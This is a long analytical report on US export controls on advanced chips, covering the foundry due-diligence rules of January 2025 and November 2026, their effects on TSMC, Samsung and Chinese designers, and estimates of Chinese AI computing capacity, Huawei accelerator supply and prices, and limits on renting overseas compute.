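In 2023 BIS gave foundries a warning sign to look for. If a chip had more than 50 billion transistors and came with HBM, the foundry had to assume that it probably needed a licence and investigate, whatever the customer said about its performance. BIS concluded a little over a year later that this was not enough, for three reasons:

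- A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still exceed the performance limits.
- A customer can have an OSAT combine modest dies into a powerful package after they leave the foundry.
- Contracts may forbid a foundry to examine the customer's design files, and performance is hard to judge even from the files.

Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm accelerator from 2020, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 mm², a TPP of 4,992 and a performance density of 6.04. A version with a tenth of the chip cut away would have 49 billion transistors and a TPP of about 4,500. Its performance density would not change, so it would still belong in the upper tier, but its transistor count would no longer trigger the warning.

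According to Reuters at the time, the Commerce Department first responded with a private letter to TSMC in November 2024, weeks after TSMC reported the match between Sophgo's chip and Huawei's. The department told TSMC to stop shipping Chinese customers chips made at 7 nm or more advanced nodes for AI accelerators or graphics processors. TSMC told the affected customers that it would stop these shipments from 11 November.

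US regulations allow BIS to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no published rule. But the letter binds only the company that receives it, and TSMC still had to work out which of its customers' chips were for AI.

### The presumption of January 2025

The foundry due diligence rule, which foundries had to follow from 31 January 2025, shifted the burden of proof for logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or newer, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) that wants to ship such a chip must presume that the chip falls in the upper performance tier and that the designer made it for data centres. The exemption for consumer chips is unavailable until someone rebuts the presumption.

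BIS wrote that the industry had asked for clearer guidance on checking customers, and that controls would work better if they used facts that a foundry can verify. The foundry always knows the node, and it can establish the number of transistors with the OSAT's help. The rule allowed three ways to rebut the presumption:

- **A trusted designer's statement.** The designer attests that the chip is below the limits. BIS accepts this only from "approved" designers, which it has reviewed and listed, and "authorised" designers, which meet certain criteria.
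- **A count by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **A count by an approved OSAT.** A packaging company on a BIS list confirms the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the transistor limit was due to rise to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS apparently expected ordinary processors to keep gaining transistors and did not want to restrict them.

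The foundry calculates a package's transistor count by multiplying the density of its process by the area of each die and adding up the dies. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so 30 billion take up about 330 mm². Counting the whole package also kept firms from evading the limit by joining small dies later, because two dies of 20 billion transistors each count as 40 billion.

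The authorised category exists because BIS cannot review every small chip company at once. It covers designers headquartered in Taiwan or in countries on BIS's A:1 and A:5 lists, which are mostly US allies and partners. Foundries must vet these less familiar customers and report sales to them. The category was due to narrow on 13 April 2026 to designers that had applied for approved status. BIS (2026) amended the rule that month, and PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies* (2026) gives the new deadline as 31 December 2026.

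Chinese designers could rely only on the transistor count. The Straits Times reports that the approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek and Realtek but no company from mainland China, and a Chinese headquarters rules out authorised status. Chinese trade press reported in early 2025 that TSMC would withhold chips at 16 nm and below from Chinese designers unless an approved packaging company (OSAT) packaged them.

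The transistor count was a rough filter, and at newer nodes it let through powerful chips. A chip with the H100's design, but cut down to 30 billion transistors at a density of 138 million per square millimetre, would measure about 218 mm². Its TPP would be about 19.4 × 218 ≈ 4,200, and its performance density would be more than three times the upper limit. Such a chip would still legally have needed a licence, because a low count removed only the presumption, not the performance limits. But the foundry again had to rely on the customer's word about performance, which BIS had set out to avoid.

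### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Most of it concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but a short part covers foundries. BIS writes in the summary that its amendments "reduce the number of pathways to overcome the presumptions" for designers in certain countries. It says the aim is to give the US government oversight of companies from those countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

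The pathways in question are the two transistor counts. National Law Review explains that a foundry or OSAT can no longer use them if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, any of the following:

- countries in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which it draws up on grounds of national security, missile technology and arms embargoes respectively, and which include China;
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for chips to be diverted.

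The foundry must check the designer's location and its ultimate parent separately. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo fails the check because of its parent, and a Japanese company's design office in Shanghai fails because of its location. Either one then needs approved status, authorised status if it meets the criteria, or a licence.

A second change requires a foundry to get a licence to ship a chip that it must treat as upper-tier, whatever the destination, if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised, according to National Law Review. Without this provision, a Chinese designer could have had its chips delivered to a third country such as Germany. The 2025 foundry rule had relied on the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and has now formally rescinded it, so it presumably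 needed another way to cover deliveries to third countries.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS also kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips, as in the older system. For example, a controlled chip made in a Taiwanese factory is still subject to US law after a Vietnamese factory solders it onto a server board.

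Foundries have had to apply the presumption since January 2025, but few people outside the industry noticed, because most phone and car chips met the transistor-count limit. Several news reports wrongly describe the presumption as new. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, for example, says that earlier controls covered only high-performance AI chips and that the new rule extends them to everything at 16 or 14 nm and below.

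### One chip under both rules

Suppose a company in Shanghai that is not on the Entity List designs a chip for TSMC's 7 nm process. The chip has 25 billion transistors and no HBM, and either TSMC or an approved OSAT packages it in Taiwan.

| Question for TSMC | Under the January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must it presume that this is a controlled AI chip? | Yes, because 7 nm is newer than 16/14 nm | Yes |
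| Can the designer's own statement rebut that? | No, the designer is neither approved nor authorised | No |
| Can a transistor count rebut it? | Yes, 25 billion is under the limit of 30 billion | No, because the designer is in China |
| Does TSMC need a licence? | No, unless it has other reason to think the chip is over the limits | Yes |

At TSMC's density, a chip with 25 billion transistors occupies about 275 mm². To reach the upper tier, a chip of that size needs a TPP of about 5.92 × 275 ≈ 1,630. An AI processor as efficient as the A100 would just exceed that, at about 1,660, while a harmless processor for a car's entertainment screen would fall far short. The January 2025 rule allowed both on the same evidence, but the November 2026 rule requires TSMC to apply for a licence for both.

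In 2025, TSMC would have needed a licence for the chip in the example if an OSAT outside the BIS list had packaged it. TSMC would also have needed one if the chip had had 32 billion transistors, but only until the limit for chips without HBM rose in 2027. If the designer is in Shanghai, TSMC now needs a licence for the chip regardless of its packaging or transistor count, so the only open questions are whether BIS grants one and how long that takes.

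### What TSMC and Samsung stopped

TSMC told its staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below until the customer had a US licence, according to two sources in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. They said Chinese designers would generally have to use the 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said it would comply with the new rules as applicable and that it does not comment on market rumours.

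Chips made at 28 nm face extra conditions even though the presumption does not apply to that node. TSMC may want to prevent customers from combining many older dies and fast memory into one processor. Such a package could reach a TPP of 4,800 even if no single die came near it.

TSMC also tightened its checks on customers. Staff are to check where a designer operates, who its parent and major shareholders are, which company packages its chips and how the chips are shipped. The shareholder check goes further than the ultimate-parent test, because a company can have a 30% Chinese shareholder without having a Chinese parent. The Sophgo case gives TSMC good reason to ask about such shareholders.

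Samsung's measures are less well documented. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, which relays the *Financial Times*, says both foundries told Chinese customers of a pause while they applied for licences. It names ByteDance and Baidu as Samsung customers, but the *Financial Times* did not establish that either had lost shipments. 박지은 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, adds that some shipments to these customers had continued and that nobody had confirmed the scale of the suspension.

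The pause probably has little effect on TSMC's finances, since Chinese customers provide only a small share of its revenue, some of it from nodes the rule doesn't cover. 세계일보's *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담* warns that both foundries will lose sales if BIS refuses the licences. Samsung has proportionally more to lose, because its foundry business is much smaller and has fewer large customers to make up for lost sales.

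South Korean packaging firms are also affected. The approved-OSAT route, which 이형두 (2026) calls a fast track in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, let them handle orders quickly for designers in third countries. According to 이형두, BIS cut the route back to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in other countries.

### Phones, cars and the licence queue

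TSMC and Samsung also paused shipments of chips for consumer electronics. The *Financial Times* describes this as the end of an exemption for chips with non-AI uses. According to 聯合新聞網's Chinese account, *FT：台積電和三星電子暫停向陸客戶出貨部分晶片 手機品牌也受影響*, a lawyer quoted by the newspaper says the two foundries must now apply for licences even for consumer chips on advanced nodes. The data-centre test is still in the regulations, but a Chinese designer cannot use it without a licence because the foundry must presume that the chip is for data centres.

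For example, Xiaomi says its XRING O1 phone processor has 19 billion transistors, which is well within the old limit, but the chip now needs a licence just as any accelerator does.

The rule does limited damage to Chinese phone makers because it mainly affects chips they design themselves. TSMC makes chips for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, according to Asianet Newsable, but most Oppo and Vivo phones use processors from MediaTek or Qualcomm, which are approved designers whose statements a foundry can still accept. Chinese designers of driver-assistance chips don't have this protection if they use TSMC's advanced nodes.

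An industry insider told the *Financial Times* that US officials would probably approve licences for phone chips, though the process could cause serious production delays. The published policy gives only partial support for that. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) summarises how BIS will treat applications under its destination-based controls:

- For China and Macau, and companies based there, BIS reviews certain lower-performance chips case by case.
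- It presumes that it will refuse all other applications involving China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
- It presumes that it will approve applications for destinations in groups D:1 and D:4 that are not also under an arms embargo.

BIS announced the case-by-case category in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The category covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and a phone processor is far below that. But BIS wrote the conditions with American products in mind. Among other things, the chip has to be on sale in the United States and pass independent testing there. Xiaomi does not sell its phones in the United States, so a processor it designs for them fits those conditions badly. BIS could waive or adapt the conditions, and the insider's optimism suggests that foundries expect it to. However, no licence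 decision under the new rule had become public by early December 2026.

Delay does harm even if BIS grants every licence. A&O Shearman notes that BIS allowed shipments already in transit on the publication date to proceed within 30 days. This did not cover wafers still in the factory. An advanced chip can spend months in production, so on 19 November TSMC was probably holding many half-finished wafers for Chinese customers without knowing whether it could deliver them.

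A designer that cannot wait can redesign its chip for 28 nm or ask SMIC for capacity at 14 nm or 7 nm. A 28 nm phone processor would be uncompetitive. SMIC has few advanced wafers to spare, and Huawei is ahead in the queue. Moving to SMIC is more realistic for the many car, television and networking chips that need nothing newer than 16 nm or 12 nm, though the designer has to redo much of the physical layout and test the result.

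### Designers outside China

Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that TSMC also paused shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance. A source told Nikkei that the rule would delay shipments to many chip developers worldwide and hit startups in many Asian countries. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed the pause. The reports do not say how many shipments it affected or for how long.

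The complaint is plausible, because the rule treats a Singaporean startup with no Chinese connection much like a Shanghai one. Neither can use the transistor count, and a company based in Singapore, Malaysia or Brazil cannot become an authorised designer, so it needs approved status or a licence, though BIS has promised to review applications for the five added countries case by case. Large American and Taiwanese designers were already on the approved list and carry on much as before, so the rule favours established companies over new ones.

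Israel is the most awkward case for Washington because it is a close US partner with a large chip-design industry but is on neither of the country lists that qualify a designer for authorised status. Holland & Knight expects Israeli designers of advanced chips to face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them.

Some of these effects look unintended. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries, and a rule based only on Chinese ownership would have required foundries to identify the owners behind the shells. A rule based on a list of countries is easier to enforce, but it also catches more companies that have done nothing wrong. Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had not generally anticipated some parts of the rule, and it advises chip designers, foundries and OSATs to consider raising concerns with BIS directly or through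 trade associations. The SIA (2025), the main US chip industry association, sent BIS detailed comments on the January 2025 version.

BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027. The 31 December 2026 deadline to apply for approved status may matter more to small designers in Japan, Europe and Taiwan. Unless BIS moves it again, those that miss it risk losing their authorised status. They could still ask the foundry to count their transistors, an option that designers in Shanghai or Singapore do not have.

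## What Chinese AI developers can get, and at what price

In 2026, until the November rule, Chinese AI developers got most of their new computing power from Huawei's accelerators and from Nvidia accelerators rented in South-East Asia. Legal orders at foreign foundries added much less, and legal imports from Nvidia had almost stopped. The rule restricts renting as well as foundry orders, so developers will have to rely more on accelerators made in China. The supply of these accelerators depends mainly on memory, and their prices rose sharply during 2026.

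### The stock of computing power

Researchers usually add up different chips in H100 equivalents. One equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, which has a TPP of 15,832. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, so it counts as about half an H100. Because the unit measures only peak arithmetic performance, it understates the usefulness of some chips and overstates that of others. Nvidia's H20 has a low rating, although its fast memory makes it very good at answering users' requests. Huawei's 910C is rated at about 0.77 H100 equivalents, but DeepSeek's researchers concluded that it performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

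The fullest public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up chips source by source.

| Source | H100 equivalents, median | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales estimates for each model |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation, using reported cases |
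| Chinese designers' accelerators | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Unit counts multiplied by published performance |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation, using known data-centre projects |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The two simulations deserve the least trust because their results depend on the author's judgement about uncertain inputs, such as the size of a cluster in Malaysia. The author chose a range of plausible values for each input, and a program drew a value from every range, added them up and repeated this 200,000 times. New information can change the results a lot. News of one alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the median for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median of 660,000 H100 equivalents for all smuggling through 2025, with a range of 290,000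 to 1.6 million.

A colleague at ChinaTalk checked the total by independently estimating what China's models need for training and use, and also got about 2.8 million. A reader's comment on the article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100 equivalents if officials counted 16-bit operations. ChinaTalk's three sources inside China add up to 1.8 million.

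ChinaTalk's table sorts chips by designer, so it has no row for foreign foundries. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000, and many of its chips contain the TSMC dies ordered through Sophgo. Those 2 to 2.9 million dies could have supplied roughly 0.6–0.8 million H100 equivalents, assuming that Huawei lost a quarter of the dies in packaging. Alibaba and Baidu, the best-known legal customers of foreign foundries, had together sold chips equivalent to about 96,000 H100s. Even if TSMC and Samsung had made all of those chips, legal foundry orders would have supplied much less computing power than Huawei's illegal orders.

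### What 2025 and 2026 added

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, close to SemiAnalysis's 805,000. Most were 910Cs, so the total comes to roughly half a million H100 equivalents. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million units, based on the memory Huawei could get for each chip. The last column below converts Epoch AI's unit counts at the rates given above.

| Chip | Memory | Units, 2026 | H100 equivalents |
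|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled Samsung HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025, but computing power grows slightly less because the 950 has smaller dies than the 910C. Epoch AI admits that the estimate for smuggled HBM is guesswork based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

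The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, is more pessimistic about Huawei. It estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, according to a paper by Feith on the Hudson Institute's website. A B300 is worth 3.4 H100s, so this equals 210,000 to 550,000 H100s. Epoch AI's total without the 910Cs is 540,000, so the two groups may disagree mainly about how much stockpiled foreign memory Huawei had left.

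Other Chinese designers add a modest amount of computing power. According to 3DTested, JP Morgan expected Cambricon to get 300,000–350,000 large dies from SMIC in 2026, perhaps equivalent to 80,000–125,000 H100s depending on the chip model. Iluvatar CoreX plans to ship 100,000 accelerators to ByteDance, equivalent to only about 18,000 H100s at the performance ChinaTalk assumes for Iluvatar's chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E has roughly the H20's computing power but less than a quarter of its memory bandwidth.

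Licensed Nvidia imports should have been a large source of AI chips in 2026, after BIS agreed in January to consider H200 sales to China case by case, but both governments created obstacles. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that by early February the State Department was pressing for tighter terms and a security review, while Beijing was considering attaching a quota of Chinese chips to every H200 order. In November 2025, Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese accelerators and had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres.

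The research firm TrendForce expected in December 2025 that Chinese suppliers would win about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. By August its forecast had risen to nearly 90% in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), which called H200 shipments highly uncertain. In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200. Chinese firms' share rose largely because Nvidia was absent, which was partly Beijing's choice.

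Rented capacity grew quickly over the same months. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published a week after the new rule, estimates that sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added 0.7 million H100 equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor have about 94% of the overseas capacity that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants.

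ChinaTalk's November model estimates rented capacity at roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, about a fifth of China's total computing power. It makes up a larger share, a third, of what Chinese firms could use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters. If 1.2 million is a fifth, the total is about 6 million, more than double the April count. Known additions account for less than half of that increase, so most of it must come from the change of model. The share is probably more reliable than the total.

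### Which input runs out first

A factory can't finish an accelerator if any one part is missing. If $L$ logic dies, $H$ stacks of HBM and $P$ units of packaging capacity are available, and one accelerator needs $l$, $h$ and $p$ of them, the number of accelerators is

$$A = \min\left(\frac{L}{l},\ \frac{H}{h},\ \frac{P}{p}\right)$$

The Ascend 950DT needs two logic dies and four HBM stacks. Nikkei's upper limit of 20,000 advanced wafers a month would leave about 132,000 wafers a year after production of 40 million phone processors. At 82 good dies per wafer, they would yield 10.8 million dies, enough for 5.4 million accelerators. Chinese HBM is enough for only the 240,000 accelerators in the table above, so the logic supply would support more than 20 times as many accelerators as the memory supply.

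This is partly because HBM uses so much silicon. If CXMT's HBM lines grow steadily from SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2025 to its estimate for the end of 2026, about 93,000–118,000 of their wafers could end up in 2026 accelerators. If Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's much smaller output, and makes 240,000 accelerators with it, each one uses roughly a third of a memory wafer or slightly more, but only a fortieth of a logic wafer.

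Foreign memory raised output well above this limit, and the arithmetic for the 910C shows how quickly it is running out:

1. Chinese firms had about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the controls of December 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80%, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei.
2. Huawei then made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which takes 6.1 million stacks. One package in five fails, so Huawei used about 7.6 million.
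3. That left 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough to begin 350,000 910Cs and finish 280,000.
4. HBM smuggled in 2025 spared enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, which gives the 430,000 in the table.

Once this stock is gone, Huawei loses about 330,000 H100 equivalents a year, over a third of its 2026 output, unless Chinese HBM or smuggling fills the gap.

Chinese HBM may be scarcer than Epoch AI assumes. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping HBM. Huawei describes the memory in its 950 series as its own technology but hasn't said who makes it. If CXMT and XMC delivered nothing usable, Huawei's 2026 output would be 240,000 units lower, a loss of about 14% of its computing power.

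Packaging is the least documented of the three inputs. Epoch AI allows for a 20% loss during packaging but sets no limit on capacity, and notes that its output figures would become upper limits if packaging ran short first. Chinese packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience, and many of the tools are not covered by the export controls, so a severe shortage seems less likely in packaging than in memory.

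SMIC has less spare logic capacity once all of Huawei's products are counted. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both kinds implies about 33,000 SMIC wafers, after packaging losses. The 910Cs would need about as many again if SMIC made all their dies, and SemiAnalysis had expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026. The 950s and 910Cs together would take around 5,500 wafers a month. With another 9,000 for phones, Huawei alone would need about 14,500, not far below Nikkei's ceiling. Memory supply limits how many HBM accelerators Huawei can make, but making more 950PRs would use up SMIC's spare wafers fairly soon.

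### What accelerators cost

In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Huawei had raised its indicated price for the 950DT above 250,000 yuan, 20–50% more than it had quoted two months earlier (*China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, The Standard, 2026). The 950PR had gone from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. The table converts these prices at 6.7 yuan to the dollar and compares them with Nvidia's B300, using Epoch AI's specifications and its rough price for the B300 outside China.

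| Accelerator | Price | H100 equivalents | Price per H100 equivalent | Memory bandwidth | Price per TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | 3.4 | $12,000 | 8 TB/s | $5,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | $37,500 | 0.5 | $74,000 | 4 TB/s | $9,400 |
| Ascend 950PR | $12,000 | 0.5 | $24,000 | 1.6 TB/s | $7,500 |
| Ascend 910C | $16,500 | 0.8 | $21,000 | 3.2 TB/s | $5,200 |

Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, the chip matches the B300 on bandwidth per dollar, which matters most when a model is generating text. At the price Reuters reported, the B300 offers nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar and six times as much arithmetic performance per dollar.

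The 950DT has the same compute dies as the 950PR but costs over three times as much. The extra $25,000 mostly buys faster memory. Epoch AI uses $15 per gigabyte as a very conservative price for smuggled HBM, and at that price the 950DT's 144 GB would cost about $2,200. Reuters's sources say grey-market HBM costs several times what buyers outside China pay, but even at $75 per gigabyte the memory would cost less than $11,000. Huawei is presumably charging what customers will pay for a chip they can't easily replace.

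These quotes may not be what large customers finally pay. Reuters reported that Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20–30%, but Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had announced no increase and that investors shouldn't believe market rumours, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Still, the older prices, from early 2026, fit with a Tom's Hardware report that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. At those prices, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in $12.5 billion. That total excludes the 950DT, which is due only in the fourth quarter.

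#### Wafers are a small part of the price

There is little evidence on wafer prices, especially for SMIC's advanced nodes. Epoch AI says that Huawei obtained roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo. If the order was for 40,000–58,000 wafers, as the die counts suggest, TSMC charged about $8,600–12,500 per wafer.

SMIC's prices matter less to AI developers than its yields and higher costs would suggest. Even at $20,000 a wafer, the two logic dies in a 950DT would cost Huawei about $490, just over 1% of the chip's price. The larger dies in a 910C would cost about $1,250, or 8% of its price. If SMIC doubled its prices, Huawei could absorb the increase with little difficulty.

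SMIC's profits are a poor measure of how scarce accelerators are. Its net profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure covers all its nodes, and most of the value of a scarce accelerator goes to Huawei and the memory supplier. SMIC's rising margins could equally come from its 28 nm lines running closer to capacity.

#### Renting

Rental contracts rarely become public with enough detail to calculate a price per chip. For example, Fudzilla's *Chinese AI Giants skirt export ban with GPU rentals* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese company, Datasection, more than $1.2 billion for access to Nvidia B200s. But hardware prices set a floor on rental prices. An owner who spreads the cost of a B300 evenly over five years of constant use has to recover $0.91 an hour, or about $0.27 per H100 equivalent. The same calculation gives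 $0.54 for the 950PR and $1.70 for the 950DT.

Electricity, buildings and profit add to these costs, and electricity widens the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 accelerators to make up for their individual weakness, draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. A developer that moves from rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia to Ascends in China can expect to pay at least twice as much for the same nominal computing power, and far more if it needs fast memory.

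### How much of this is the controls?

Memory would have become more expensive in 2026 even without export controls, because AI companies everywhere are competing for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Micron's chief executive told analysts in June that the memory market would stay tight beyond 2027, because new factories take years to build. Nvidia, the world's largest HBM buyer, is reducing the memory in its next flagship accelerator, according to Epoch AI.

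The controls account for the difference between Chinese prices and prices elsewhere. Buyers outside China face the same shortage, but they can sign supply contracts with the three big producers. Since December 2024, Chinese designers have had to use grey-market dealers, who charge several times as much. The shortage also makes the controls more effective, because a producer that has sold out has little reason to risk selling to a distributor it doubts.

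The price of the 950PR rose by about a third in 2026, more than the 22% increase for the 910C, which uses HBM. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR doesn't use HBM, the HBM controls don't directly restrict its memory supply. A general rise in memory prices and strong demand probably explain most of the increase. The controls may still have contributed indirectly, since customers who can't get a 950DT or an H200 may buy 950PRs instead. Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips also increases demand for the 950PR.

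Chinese developers also have less money than their American rivals. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese start-ups have even less secure funding. DeepSeek paused a planned funding round in July after a transcript of its founder's four-hour session with investors circulated online, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

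Huawei's high prices and limited supply together restrict how much computing power Chinese developers can get. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. That would have bought about 650,000 H100 equivalents in Nvidia B300s, or about 100,000 in Huawei 950DTs, if Alibaba had spent it all on accelerators. A richer company could buy more 950DTs, but Huawei would still have only a few hundred thousand to sell.

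### How developers have responded

The leading Chinese developers have mostly tried to keep training on Nvidia hardware while moving the work of serving users to Chinese chips. Practitioners at the World AI Conference in Shanghai put Huawei's accelerators about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and one called them "less than H100", according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Developers still trained the most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, through partners abroad. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, according to ChinaTalk.

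DeepSeek has tried hardest to move its training from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascends. It had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans, so it trained its models in China while Alibaba and ByteDance trained theirs in South-East Asia. It then tried to train its R2 model on Ascends. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek and Huawei have continued to work together on later chips. Huawei could gain a good deal from this work, because Nvidia's software improved partly because demanding customers exposed its faults.

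Huawei is ByteDance's largest Chinese supplier of chips, followed by Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX. In June, Reuters reported that Iluvatar would deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026, mainly to run its Doubao chatbot. By September that figure had risen to 100,000, and Iluvatar had given up chips meant for its own use. ByteDance was still short of chips, even though it is the best-funded of these buyers.

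Scarcity has also encouraged developers to make models that need less computing. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, links this to both the export restrictions and tighter access to finance. One common design is the mixture-of-experts model, which is split into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word. Spreading the parts over hundreds of linked accelerators suits Huawei's large systems, because each chip holds less and most of the messages between chips are tiny. Such techniques save China money but don't necessarily close the gap with American developers, who use them too.

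CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that, after the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of the company's next models. Lau also said that all Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on domestic chips, which he thought were improving very fast. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its planned data centres abroad. Executives have some reason to overstate the harm, since investors may otherwise blame them for late models, but a delay is plausible if Tencent's next model depended on clusters abroad.

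### The limits on renting

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China or owned by a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Four of Nvidia's newest Blackwell racks would exceed it. The limit is less than half the annual allowance per customer in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

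Several provisions make the limit difficult to get round:

- Capacity in linked data centres counts together, even if the link is only digital.
- Access through an intermediary counts.
- The chip seller has to obtain the data centre's records on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the Chinese use unless the seller resolves the doubt.
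- The requirement continues after delivery. A data centre that later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs BIS's permission, even if the chips were bought for someone else.

Keeping the present 1.2 million H100 equivalents below the limit would take nearly 1,600 separate, unlinked data centres.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case and expects about a hundred more a year, according to ChinaTalk, which adds that operators who miss the deadline risk restrictions on their future supplies. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already banned some of this business, where a Chinese company is the data centre's main user. Many operators had thought this was legal, so the reinterpretation gives them another reason to apply for a licence or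 drop the customer. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if someone reports each month what was shipped and to whom, according to National Law Review. The rule mainly targets smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

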